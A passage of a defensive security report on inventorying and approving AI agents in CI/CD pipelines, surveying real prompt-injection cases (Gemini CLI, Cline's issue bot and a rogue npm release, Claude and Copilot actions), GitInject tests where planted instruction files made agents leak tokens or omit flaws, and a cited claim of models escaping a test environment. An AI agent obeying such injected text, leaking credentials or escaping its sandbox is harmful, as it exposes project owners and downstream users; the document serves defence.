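Security researchers have taken control of many pipeline agents, usually in copies of real projects or in repositories they set up themselves. Public accounts of harm by real attackers are much rarer, and the clearest comes from Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool. In most of these cases the owners had added the agent on purpose and knew it was running, so a list of agents alone would have prevented little. A record of what each agent could do and who could reach it would often have helped them spot the problem.

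### Google's issue-sorting agent

Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in the tool's own public repository. The workflow put each issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, so anyone who could open an issue could add text to that prompt. The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a workflow token that could change issues and pull requests. It could run four commands, which printed text and viewed, edited or commented on issues.

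In December 2025, the security company Aikido showed that hidden instructions in an issue could make the agent publish its credentials in that same issue (Daelman, *PromptPwnd*). Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and obtained no valid Google tokens. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

Anyone filling in the ten fields for this agent would have found that the same job handled strangers' text and held three secrets, with no guard to keep outsiders away. The tool list is easier to misjudge because it contains no unrestricted shell, but a command that edits a public issue can also publish a key in it.

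Aikido calls the general pattern PromptPwnd and says it affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with companies on fixes. Daelman writes that only some of the workflows have a confirmed route for an attack, and that some of those require a collaborator's permissions. The five companies may therefore have had risky workflows that no outsider could start. Aikido sells a scanner for this problem, and nobody outside the company can check the number.

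The same article calls Claude's `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with that setting could almost always obtain a privileged token, even when Claude itself fetched the attacker's text. This supports Trail of Bits' view that fetching an issue doesn't make it safe to read.

### Cline's issue bot and the unauthorised release

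Seventeen days after Aikido's article appeared, Cline added a workflow with that setting. The workflow was meant to have Claude give a first response to every new issue, and any GitHub user could trigger it. It put the issue's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude a full shell and tools for editing files and browsing the web.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the issue bot's workflow token could only read code and change issues. The keys for publishing Cline's software were in another workflow, which built a release every night. However, GitHub Actions can cache files to speed up later runs, and workflows on the same branch share the cache. Someone who controlled the issue bot could alter the cached files, and the nightly workflow would then run them with access to the publishing keys. Those keys could also publish ordinary releases.

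According to *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan, the researcher who found the weakness, tried to report it privately on 1 January 2026 and then sent several reminders. Cline didn't act until the researcher published the details on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. A management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished.

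The next day, an anonymous person emailed adnanthekhan to say they had working Cline credentials. The researcher passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about eight hours and didn't affect Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline found that the tool's own program file was identical to the one in the previous release. It rated the impact on users as low, but whoever had the token could have published something much more harmful.

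Neither account identifies the attacker or proves how they obtained the token. adnanthekhan found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache tampering, and considers the issue bot the most obvious way in, though not a certain one. Cline says the bot's weakness was the cause. An attacker did real harm by publishing the unauthorised release, but the agent's role in it is a strong inference.

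Cline's own team had just added this agent, so Cline didn't need a search to find it. A completed record would have put the agent near the top of any ranking, because outsiders could start it and it had full shell access. But the secrets field would have listed only the Anthropic key, because the publishing keys belonged to another job. For an agent that can run commands, the record should also show whether other workflows in the repository load the shared cache, and which secrets those workflows can use.

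A quarterly re-review would have come too late, because the bot ran for only 50 days before Cline removed it, and the suspicious failures began on day 41. Someone needed to question the open guard and the shell before the first run. Failing that, an owner who read security reports could have removed the workflow on day 11. Other maintainers have also been slow to reply to reports. Wang and colleagues prioritised 187 of their cases for disclosure and had received 26 responses from maintainers when they published.

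Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing keys. It no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and when it replaces a credential, it tests whether the old one still works.

In November 2026, Worty and Madder described a similar route through OpenAI's Codex repository in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. It starts from the issue-labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues had used as their example, and leads out of the agent's sandbox and through GitHub's cache towards the Codex package on npm. This was research, not an attack on Codex users, but it suggests that Cline's problem may not be unusual. The agent's only task was to choose labels, so a record of its purpose would not have shown that a release was at risk.

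### Attempts in public repositories

Microsoft has also seen real people try to influence agents from several vendors in public repositories. Some hid instructions in parts of an issue that GitHub doesn't display but a model still reads.

In one case, an agent's job was to resolve new issues in a copy of a large open-source documentation project. Any user could reach it by opening an issue. It could search and read the repository and open pull requests. Someone posted what looked like a feature request, and the agent added hidden malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automated step had merged the change, the attacker could have stolen site visitors' login sessions.

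Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to practise, and it reports no harm to visitors. A company can't scan a stranger's copy of its repository. But if it runs the same workflow in the original, it should record that outsiders can cause the agent to propose code. The remaining protection is whoever reviews the pull request, so the company should also record whether anything can merge the agent's changes without human review.

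### A guard that trusted every bot

The owners of the Google and Cline workflows could have found the danger in their own files. In January 2026, a flaw in Anthropic's action left workflows open to attack even though their files looked safe. The action was supposed to run only for people with write access, but it also accepted every GitHub App, whatever the app's permissions.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains why this let anyone past the guard. Anyone can register a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in a public repository even if nobody has installed it there. The flaw affected workflows with a fixed prompt, but workflows that waited for an `@claude` mention also checked that the caller was human.

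These agents sorted issues, reviewed code and did similar tasks. An attacker who misled one could obtain credentials for the Claude app, which can change code and workflow files. Anthropic ran a workflow with such an agent in the action's own repository, so an attacker might have altered the action and, through it, reached the projects that depend on it.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human caller by default. RyotaK then also reported that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, let anyone past the guard. Anthropic closed several routes by which such a workflow could leak secrets, the last of them in April. RyotaK reports real attacks on variants of this unsafe setup, including the one on Cline, but none that used the bot flaw.

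A careful inventory from early January would have followed Anthropic's documentation and wrongly recorded the guard as "write access required (default)". A scheduled re-review would probably have repeated the mistake, because the workflow file hadn't changed. A record of the exact version each agent ran would have let the company find the affected agents as soon as the fix came out.

One fix did not end the problem. CodeAnt AI found the mismatch between events in version 1.0.185, which came long after RyotaK's findings, and it was rated "High" severity. The tool list can mislead just as the guard can. In a laboratory test, Microsoft found that Claude's file-reading tool could reach the Anthropic key, although the action had removed the key from the shell's environment. Anthropic blocked this in Claude Code 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft's report. Until then, an agent that could only read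 files might have looked safer in an inventory than it was.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) shows that text on GitHub could lead agents from three vendors to reveal credentials, which the attacker could also collect on GitHub. Guan demonstrated the method in tests and doesn't report that anyone had used it to steal from a real project.

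| Agent | Purpose | Who could reach it | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Check pull requests for security flaws | Author of a pull request | Anthropic key, workflow token | Blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI action | Work on issues | Anyone who could open and comment on an issue | Gemini key | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
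| GitHub Copilot Agent | Work on an issue and open a pull request | Author of an issue, after someone assigned it to Copilot | Four credentials | Called it a known limitation and looked into further restrictions |

An outsider could repeat the Claude result only where the workflow's trigger makes secrets available to pull requests from forks. The agent had far more authority than it needed, with no list of permitted tools and a shell that could read every key in the job. Anthropic told Guan that the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

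As extra protection for Copilot, GitHub removed keys from the shell's environment, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and limited its network connections, but Guan got past all three measures. The person who assigned the issue could see only an innocent request, because GitHub's page didn't display the rest of the text.

Two of the vendors' changes left the agents with much of their authority. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Gemini kept the same tools and gained only new instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Claude should still work in principle with different wording, but hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix.

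Users were also unlikely to hear about the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a software flaw. A scanner that checks for catalogued flaws would have had nothing to match. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Guan as certain that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version.

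An inventory could have identified those users, but only if it included the agent. Claude Code Security Review, for example, is separate from Anthropic's main action and isn't among the five names on Trail of Bits' list. Finding Copilot requires session records rather than a file scan. Once the agents are in the inventory, a reviewer can see without an advisory that a code-review agent with an unrestricted shell and access to keys has more authority than its task requires.

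GitHub's stricter Agentic Workflows have also proved vulnerable. Levi's *GitLost* describes another demonstration by researchers, in which the security company Noma posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and got the agent to reveal data from the organisation's private ones. The agent presumably had wider access than an ordinary workflow token gives. Its record should name every repository it can read, because a reviewer who checked only the permissions for the repository it runs in would miss the exposure.

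### GitInject's live tests

GitInject, the framework by Isbarov and colleagues, tests several vendors' agents with the same kinds of attack. This can show whether a weakness exists across vendors, which single cases can't. For each test, the framework creates a new public repository on GitHub, installs a workflow and submits a pull request, issue or comment containing the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. The framework then checks what the agent did and deletes the repository. The researchers used their own accounts and keys, so no outside project was at risk.

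They chose live repositories because an attack often depends on details of the machine, such as where an earlier step stored a token. They also ran comparable tests in three simulators. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, and the other two missed all 14.

The main experiment covered eleven attack scenarios and five workflows from four providers. Not every scenario suited every workflow, which left 23 combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times with each model they tested on it. A combination counts as successful in the table if the attack worked with at least one model.

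| Provider | Combinations tested | Successful | Examples of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 3 | Leaked a workflow token, missed a planted flaw |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | Leaked a workflow token, missed a planted flaw |
| Google | 8 | 5 | Leaked a workflow token and a Gemini key |
| Cline | 3 | 2 | Listed the owner's private repositories |

All four providers had at least one failure that the researchers rated high severity. All were also open to a simpler attack, in which a very long pull request runs up the owner's bill. With Claude Opus 4.7, one such pull request cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused.

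### Instructions that arrive with the contribution

The most serious failures involved files that give agents standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md` and its Codex equivalent, `AGENTS.md`. Agents follow these files because they normally come from the project's owners. But when a workflow copies a pull request onto the runner for review, the copy may include a new or altered instruction file that no maintainer has accepted. The contributor can then instruct the agent reviewing their pull request.

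In one test, the pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that narrowed what the reviewer should comment on. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the instruction file was absent.

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether the file or the wording mattered by putting the same text in an instruction file and in a pull request's description. They made 14 comparisons, covering two attacks on each of the seven models that had followed a malicious instruction file. The attack worked through the file in all 14, but through the description in only four. Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, did not. A better model may help, but a team can't assume that the next one will solve the problem.

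The file attacks on Claude Code also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. However, five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The researchers calculate that five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and five failures with a rate as high as 43%.

GitInject also covers only fully automated setups, in which an outside contribution starts the agent without anyone's approval. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve such runs first, which blocks the attack if the maintainer refuses but leaves the risk unchanged if they approve.

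The researchers also changed the trigger in Google's published workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, so that outsiders' pull requests would run with access to secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key depended on this change, so that result doesn't apply to the workflow as published.

The Claude and Codex review workflows kept the `pull_request` trigger. Their results seem to apply most directly to projects that have loosened the default limits on secrets and on who can start the agent. The corpus of exposed workflows shows that such repositories exist, but the 15 successes are not an estimate of how many projects an outsider could attack.

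The researchers also tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. A one-line setting that stops the checkout step from storing the workflow token on disk blocked three of them without affecting the five ordinary review tasks. Using that setting, a shorter tool list and the removal of Markdown files before the review together blocked seven, but one ordinary task failed. Accepting only trusted authors blocked all nine but left outside contributors without automated review.

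A scan of the main branch would not find a malicious instruction file that exists only in the contributor's pull request. A scan can show that a workflow copies the contributor's version of the repository before it starts an agent. The "readable input" field should then list that version as a possible source of instructions, whatever the main branch's `CLAUDE.md` contains.

That entry needs rechecking when the agent's version changes, because vendors keep adding types of configuration file. Tenable (2026) found that Anthropic's action would also load a file other than `CLAUDE.md` from a contributor's branch, and that this file could start additional programs. If a trusted user then triggered the action, those programs could run with access to all the workflow's secrets. A team that had guarded only against changes to `CLAUDE.md` would still have been exposed. The first response to Tenable's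 report, in February 2026, classed the problem as a configuration issue, but Anthropic later fixed it in version 1.0.78.

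## Choosing a discovery tool and checking its claims

A company that doesn't want to write its own scanner can buy a product or use a free tool. Some of these tools list agents, but most report only agents whose settings look dangerous, which can leave many others out of the inventory. Vendors rarely say how many agents their products miss, so a buyer has to measure that.

### What the tools read and report

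Five tools search pipeline configuration for agents. Pillar sells one. The security company Praetorian publishes another, Trajan, as free open-source software. Aikido publishes rules for Opengrep, a program that searches code for patterns. sisakulint scans GitHub workflow files. cai-miner is a free tool that Ogenrwot and colleagues wrote for their study.

| Tool | What it reads | What it reports | Platforms |
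|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Pipeline configuration, activity on runners | Agents and their risks, with severity, source file and suggested fix | Several, which its launch post doesn't name |
| Trajan | Workflow files, secrets, runners and other platform settings | Vulnerabilities, with file and line | GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, Jenkins |
| Aikido's rules | Workflow files | Risky patterns | GitHub, GitLab |
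| sisakulint | Workflow files | Risky settings | GitHub |
| cai-miner | Workflow files on the default branch, with their history | Evidence of agents, graded by strength | GitHub |

sisakulint shows how a useful scanner can fail as an inventory. One of its three AI rules looks for `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`. The rule in sisaku-security's *AI Action Excessive Tools Rule* looks for shell or file-editing tools in workflows that outsiders can trigger, and sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* covers outsiders' text pasted into a prompt. As documented, none of them would report the labelling example, which keeps the default guard, allows two narrow commands and puts only an issue number in the prompt. That may be right for a scanner of dangerous settings, but the agent still belongs in the inventory.

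The rules also miss some dangerous agents. sisaku-security lists three affected actions, and neither OpenAI's `codex-action` nor Google's action for Gemini CLI is among them. A Codex workflow lets everyone in through a different setting, `allow-users: "*"`, which the rule doesn't check. The rule about tools reads only `claude_args`, so it can't report shell access granted in a separate settings file.

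Aikido's rules are similarly narrow. According to Wang and colleagues, they mainly match a few risky Claude Code settings and untrusted text placed directly in a prompt field. BeyondMachines' article *PromptPwnd* reports that Aikido's free scanner accepts GitHub and GitLab repositories and that a web page checks single files, so the rules are easy to try.

Trajan covers more platforms than the other four tools. It has 32 detection modules and looks for six kinds of AI-specific weakness, including leaked tokens and injected code. A companion program, Julius, contacts the addresses it finds in workflow files and identifies which of more than 30 model services is at each one. This could reveal a model step that uses an unfamiliar address. Praetorian says Trajan fetches workflow files through each platform's interface. Jenkins freestyle jobs and classic Azure pipelines have no such files, so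 a buyer who uses them should check whether Trajan can read them.

Pillar makes the broadest claim. Sarig and Cohen describe its output as a single, prioritised inventory of every AI agent in a customer's pipelines, but their launch post includes no figures for missed agents or false alarms. The product also includes a runner monitor that can alert or block when an agent tries to access a secret outside its declared scope or makes a forbidden network connection.

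For a plain list of agents on GitHub, cai-miner is the best documented free tool. Its catalogue covers 12 named agents, and a company can add its own. However, Ogenrwot and colleagues warn that it may miss agents inside composite actions and shared workflows in other repositories.

Several other products look for agents elsewhere, and a buyer could mistake them for pipeline scanners. Mend's *AI Agent Frameworks* describes searching source code for signs of known agent-building toolkits, typically the lines that load them. This finds agents that a company is writing, but it would miss a workflow that calls Anthropic's action, because the workflow contains no such line. DefendAI's open-source *AgentDiscover Scanner* searches source code and monitors live network connections. In its published example, the monitoring lasts ten seconds, so it would rarely detect a pipeline agent while it is running.

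Straiker's Discover AI covers coding tools, productivity platforms and agent frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *Straiker enables visibility and runtime protection for enterprise AI agents*. Wiz entered the market in November with an agent that looks for hidden AI risks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026). Anyone considering either product for pipelines should ask which workflow files it opens.

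### The one direct comparison

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI and four other tools on the same 13,392 workflows. PIScanner looks for AI-related keywords near untrusted text. Opengrep used Aikido's rules. Argus and CodeQL are general taint analysers for workflows. The researchers gave both of them TaintAWI's list of prompt fields so that they would treat a prompt as a place where untrusted text can do harm.

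| Tool | Alerts | Share of the 496 confirmed cases | Share of the 103 prompt-to-agent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIScanner | 2,079 | 78 (16%) | 76% |
| Opengrep with Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 (15%) | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 (13%) | 64% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 (15%) | 74% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 (100%) | 100% |

TaintAWI's perfect score results from how the test was designed. The researchers drew the list of 496 cases from TaintAWI's own alerts, then measured every tool against that list. The list could not include any case TaintAWI had missed, so TaintAWI was certain to score 100%. The meaningful figure is its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, which was 95.6%.

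The other four tools scored low because their analysis stops at the prompt, so they found none of the 393 cases that were only prompt-to-script. They found between 64% and 76% of the prompt-to-agent cases. A company that runs agents but no model steps would therefore miss far fewer cases with one of these tools than the 16% suggests.

The 13 missed cases mentioned earlier give some idea of TaintAWI's true coverage. They came from a sample of 400 alerts, 100 from each of the other tools, so 3.25% of the sampled alerts were real. If that rate held for PIScanner's other 2,000 or so alerts, about 65 would be real. TaintAWI would then have found 88% of the enlarged set of cases and PIScanner 25%. This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues don't break the 13 down by tool, and it leaves out any case that no tool reported.

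None of these figures measures how well a tool discovers agents. The researchers chose every workflow in the corpus because it called an action on their list, so they had done the hardest part of an inventory before they compared the tools. An alert outside the 496 may also point to a real agent with a working guard. That alert would be a false alarm in a search for exploitable workflows, but the agent would still belong in an inventory.

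### General scanners disagree as well

In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine general scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. They then labelled 54 of the workflows by hand and compared each scanner's reports with those labels, rather than with one tool's findings. None of the ten kinds of weakness they studied is specific to AI, but the results show that a product's list of features reveals little about its performance.

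Two of the broadest scanners, poutine and zizmor, both have rules for seven of the ten kinds of weakness. In the hand-labelled workflows, poutine had a precision of 0.57 and a recall (the share of real weaknesses a tool finds) of 0.11, while zizmor had a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.59. The researchers had confirmed 71 weaknesses of these seven kinds, so poutine made roughly 14 reports and got eight right, while zizmor made about 180 and got 42 right. A team with only an hour to spare might prefer poutine's shorter list, but would miss almost nine in ten of the weaknesses.

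Two tools can also report similar totals while counting different things. Across all 2,722 workflows, poutine reported 201 risky triggers and zizmor 196, but poutine looked for a risky trigger combined with a dangerous later step, whereas zizmor looked only for the trigger.

Five scanners differed widely even on the narrow task of finding actions without a fixed version. Their recall ranged from 0.14 for zizmor to 0.98 for scorecard. One of the five, scharf, also reported commented-out lines.

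Fares and colleagues recommend combining scanners. Most took less than half a second per workflow, so running two or three adds little delay, although semgrep took 28 seconds. The study used scanner versions from the first half of 2025, and newer versions may score differently. Anyone who combines tools to build an inventory also has to merge the results so that two alerts about one agent produce one entry.

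### Do pipeline agents need a new kind of scanner?

Sarig and Cohen argue that older scanners treat a pipeline as fixed text and therefore can't reveal what an agent will do or which credentials it will use. Both depend on the model's output, which is generated after the scan. If Sarig and Cohen are right, a company needs a new kind of product.

Sceptics reply that the underlying problem is old. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, focuses on permissions and system design, and argues that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a better one with tight limits. His examples include OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. He attributes this to weak network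 isolation and disabled safety filters. Spacelift, which sells infrastructure automation, says a pipeline agent inherits every problem the pipeline already has, "plus a few new ones".

The vendors are right that you can't tell from a workflow file alone what an agent will do. Isbarov and colleagues showed that an instruction file in an unmerged pull request can redirect an agent without any change to the workflow file, and that this works on some models but not others.

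Older scanners may still be able to judge the danger. Pillar's two most serious findings, excessive agency and untrusted triggers, come from reading configuration. CodeQL, an older general-purpose tool, found 74% of the prompt-to-agent cases once the researchers had specified where the prompts were, and for those cases it mostly needed a list of names.

TaintAWI relies on more than a list of model steps. It also has a rule that treats a model's answer as untrusted, and when Wang and colleagues switched that rule off, the tool's coverage fell from 496 cases to 103. An established scanner could adopt such a rule.

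The sceptics' account explains the damage in the known cases better than it explains how the attackers got in. Cline's attacker needed a publishing token that should no longer have worked, and is suspected of having reached it through a shared cache. The working token and the shared cache are ordinary weaknesses, and fixing either could have prevented the release whatever the model did.

Tighter permissions can't remove the risk entirely, though, because an agent that labels issues has to be able to change labels. In Google's example workflow, text in one issue could cause the agent to change the labels on another, using only the access its task required.

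The usual fix for script injection, where outside text runs as code, doesn't close the new route either. GitHub corrected its issue-summary template by passing the model's answer to the shell as a quoted variable, so the shell can't run any of it as a command. But a stranger's issue can still influence what the model writes, and the workflow still posts the model's answer as a comment. Wang and colleagues therefore place the flaw where prompt injection and script injection overlap, and argue that neither category fully covers it.

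Spacelift's middle position fits the evidence best. To find exposed agents, a company could reasonably start by adding AI rules to a scanner it already uses. But it needs a monitor to record or block what an agent does during a run, because a file scanner can't do either, even with new rules.

### A test to run before buying

A buyer can test a tool by planting agents in known locations and counting how many it finds. The buyer writes the list of planted agents and withholds it from the vendor until the results are in. Because the list doesn't come from any tool's output, no tool gets full marks automatically the way TaintAWI did.

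The planted agents should go into private repositories in a separate test organisation, with harmless prompts and fake keys. A static scanner needs only the files, so the workflows can stay switched off. To test a runtime monitor, the buyer has to run a few of the agents on a harmless task, on both a company runner and a GitHub-hosted one.

The buyer should test a scanner on workflows that differ in the ways real files do, such as the vendor, the trigger, the spelling of the command and the number of files between the workflow and the agent. A scanner that applies fixed rules will find either all or none of five identical copies, so the buyer learns almost nothing from them. Some workflows should have safe settings and others dangerous ones, so the buyer can see whether the tool lists agents or only reports risks.

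The test also needs decoys, meaning files that resemble agents but don't run one. Known errors suggest what to include:

- a step that installs Claude Code but never starts it
- an agent action on a commented-out line
- a model key that only a product's own tests use
- an action from GitHub's "AI-assisted" category that contains no model
- a Jenkins file that uses "agent" to mean a runner

A result counts as a hit only if it points to the right file and identifies the step as an agent or model step. A warning that Anthropic's action has no fixed version doesn't count, even though it refers to the right line. Several alerts about one agent count as one hit.

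Suppose that Acme plants 40 agents and model steps and 20 decoys, and a tool produces these results:

| Planted item | Planted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Named action in a workflow file | 5 | 5 |
| Command in a script step | 5 | 3 |
| Compiled agentic workflow | 5 | 0 |
| Agent one or more files away | 5 | 2 |
| Model step | 5 | 4 |
| Agent in a container image or separate script | 5 | 0 |
| Hosted app or Copilot automation | 5 | 0 |
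| Agent in GitLab or Jenkins | 5 | 1 |
| Decoys | 20 | 5 |

The tool found 15 of 40, a recall of 38%. 15 of its 20 reports were correct, so its precision was 75%. But Acme chose how many of each kind of item to plant, and a different mix would have changed both percentages.

A better estimate weights each form by how common it is:

expected share found = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of a company's agents that have form i, and hᵢ is the share of planted agents of that form that the tool found. With the shares Ogenrwot and colleagues found among new agent workflows in the third quarter of 2026, Acme's tool would find about 0.421 × 1 (named actions) + 0.276 × 0.6 (commands) + 0.266 × 0 (compiled workflows) = 59% of agents. At a company where 80% of agents are named actions and the rest are commands, it would find 92%. Neither estimate includes hosted apps or automations. The 0.6 comes from only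 five examples, so small differences between two products mean little.

Decoys show what kinds of mistake a tool makes but not how often it will make them. To estimate that, Acme should run the tool on its real repositories and check by hand a random sample of perhaps 100 alerts and another of 100 workflow files in which the tool reported nothing. If none of those 100 files contains an agent, up to about 3% of all such files could still contain one, at the 95% confidence level. In a company with 5,000 such files, that is up to about 150 files with missed agents.

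Acme should add one more test repository and deny the tool access to it. The tool should report this repository as "not scanned". If it reports no agents there, it could do the same for any real repository it fails to open. Acme should set its pass marks before it sees the results. It might accept a tool that misses container images, if it checks those in another way, but it should reject one that reports no agents in the repository it couldn't read, however well it does on the rest.

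## Approving new agents and blocking unapproved ones

Scanners and logs find agents that are already running, which can be too late, as with Cline's issue bot. An approval procedure requires someone to review an agent's guard and tools before its first run. Technical controls can block agents that haven't been approved, but each control covers only some of the ways to start an agent.

### The request and the decision

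The ten fields of an inventory record also work as a request form. The requester fills in every field except the last review, and also explains why a fixed script wouldn't do the job and how to switch the agent off.

The person who decides whether to approve an agent should be outside the requesting team and have the authority to accept the risk for the company. An engineer on the platform team, which maintains the company's pipelines, could approve an agent that only colleagues can influence and that can't change code. The security team should decide about any agent that strangers can influence or that can run shell commands. Whoever holds the AI administrator role, which GitHub introduced along with its agent control plane, could decide about hosted agents.

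Suppose that Acme's support team wants an agent to label the issues that customers post in a public repository:

| Item | What the team asks for | What Acme grants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "Support team" | Priya Shah, with a named deputy |
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | The same |
| Readable input | Title and text of the issue | The same |
| Tools | Full shell | A choice of labels from a fixed list |
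| Token permissions | Write to code and issues | Read only; a separate job applies the label |
| Secrets | The company-wide model key | Its own key, with a spending limit |
| Cache | GitHub's default | None |
| Version | `v1` | One exact version |

Acme accepts the open trigger because an agent that ignored customers' issues would be useless here. It limits the agent's tools and permissions instead, so a malicious issue can cause nothing worse than a wrong label. The cache row is there because of the Cline case. GitHub has since added a setting, `cache-mode`, that restricts a workflow or job to the cache access it needs.

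Most new agents can start from the same defaults: read-only access, no shell, no shared cache and a guard that admits only people with write access. A team that wants more must give a written reason. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* similarly recommends that teams document the purpose, name an owner and review the risk each time they switch off one of GitHub's built-in protections.

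The pull request that adds an agent's workflow should also add the agent's record to the inventory, with the approver's name, the date and any conditions. Acme could keep a small inventory file in each repository for these records. An automatic check then runs the static scan on every pull request and fails if it finds an agent that has no record or has wider permissions than its record allows. The check has to come from a central repository, because a pull request can change the workflows in its own repository.

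Hosted apps and Copilot automations aren't added through pull requests, so someone has to write their records by hand, ideally before switching them on. Acme should also record refusals, so that the next team with the same idea doesn't have to repeat the discussion.

### Reviewers for workflow files

On GitHub, a project can assign folders to particular people in a `CODEOWNERS` file, and a branch rule can block a merge until one of those people approves. If the platform team owns `.github/workflows`, someone who knows what an agent looks like will read the three new lines that add one, which an ordinary reviewer might approve without a close look. This is the broadest control on agents in workflow files because it covers both named actions and commands in script steps.

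The rule doesn't cover files elsewhere. The agent in `acme/shop` was in `.github/actions`, and a developer could also put one in a script that the workflow already runs. So the platform team should also own the folders that hold these actions and scripts, along with `CLAUDE.md`, similar instruction files and `CODEOWNERS` itself. The rule also applies only to merges, so it doesn't stop a workflow with the `pull_request` trigger from running from an unmerged pull request.

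The approval may not come from a person. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that GitHub once let workflows approve pull requests, and that this satisfied rules requiring approval. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but left the permissive option on to avoid breaking existing workflows. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review*, Copilot can now approve pull requests too. A company should switch off approvals by workflows, test whether Copilot's approval counts towards the company's approval rules, and name people as the owners of its pipeline files.

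### Why an allowlist misses script steps

An action allowlist names the actions and shared workflows that an organisation's pipelines may call. A workflow that calls anything else fails. GitHub opened this control to all its plans in February 2026. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to block a particular action or version by putting `!` in front of its name. GitHub applies these blocks last, so they override any entry that would allow the action. An organisation can use a block to stop an action everywhere at once if it turns out to be malicious.

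The policy governs only what a workflow calls with a `uses` line. These two steps install and run Copilot's command-line tool without one:

```yaml
steps:
  - run: npm install -g @github/copilot
  - run: copilot -p "Suggest a label for the newest issue"
```

Script steps that start an agent would run even if the allowlist contained no actions. Withholding stored keys wouldn't stop them either, because this tool can sign in with the workflow token. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that more than a quarter of newly detected agent workflows start an agent from a script step, so this is a large gap.

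An allowlist can make a pipeline less secure. If Acme leaves out Anthropic's action, a developer who wants Claude can install Claude Code with a command instead, and lose the action's built-in guard. Allowing one agent action that the security team has examined would be safer, because developers would have an approved way to use an agent.

A company needs other measures to stop agents in script steps. The static scan can look for known agent commands in every pull request. Administrators can withhold model keys from repositories that have no approved agent, switch off Copilot's command-line tool for teams that don't need it, and block model vendors' addresses on the company's own runners. A determined developer could still get around most of these measures, but one who simply didn't know about the procedure would learn of it.

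### Exact versions

When a company approves an action, it approves the code as it is that day, but the code can change later. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, describes how attackers stole a powerful token from Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and in March 2026 moved most of the version tags of Trivy's GitHub actions to malicious code. Pipelines that called those actions by tag ran the malicious code the next time they started. Researchers later estimated that the campaign had exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials.

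A workflow that named an exact commit would not have picked up the change. GitHub's August 2025 policy lets administrators require this. If they do, any workflow that calls an action without a full commit identifier fails. But an action pinned to a commit can itself call other actions by tag, and the code behind those tags can still change.

Lockfiles, which GitHub made generally available on 28 October, close that gap (GitHub, 2026). `actions.lock` records the exact commit of each action and of every action it calls, while the workflow file keeps its readable tags. Administrators can require lockfiles across an enterprise, an organisation or a repository. GitHub warns that a lockfile doesn't show whether the locked code is safe, so someone still has to review it first.

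Even a complete lockfile pins only some of an agent's components, so the approval should also specify the agent program's version and the model.

Pinning also delays security fixes. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of `actions/checkout` that refuses, in common dangerous setups, to copy unreviewed code from an outsider's fork. Workflows that used a supported tag such as `v4` later got the protection automatically, but TechRepublic notes that those pinned to a commit needed an update. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, can propose the new version and correct the lockfile in the same pull request. Pinning is worth the extra work for agents with valuable credentials as long as somebody reads those pull requests; otherwise, an agent may keep a known flaw for years.

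### Rules on who and what may start a workflow

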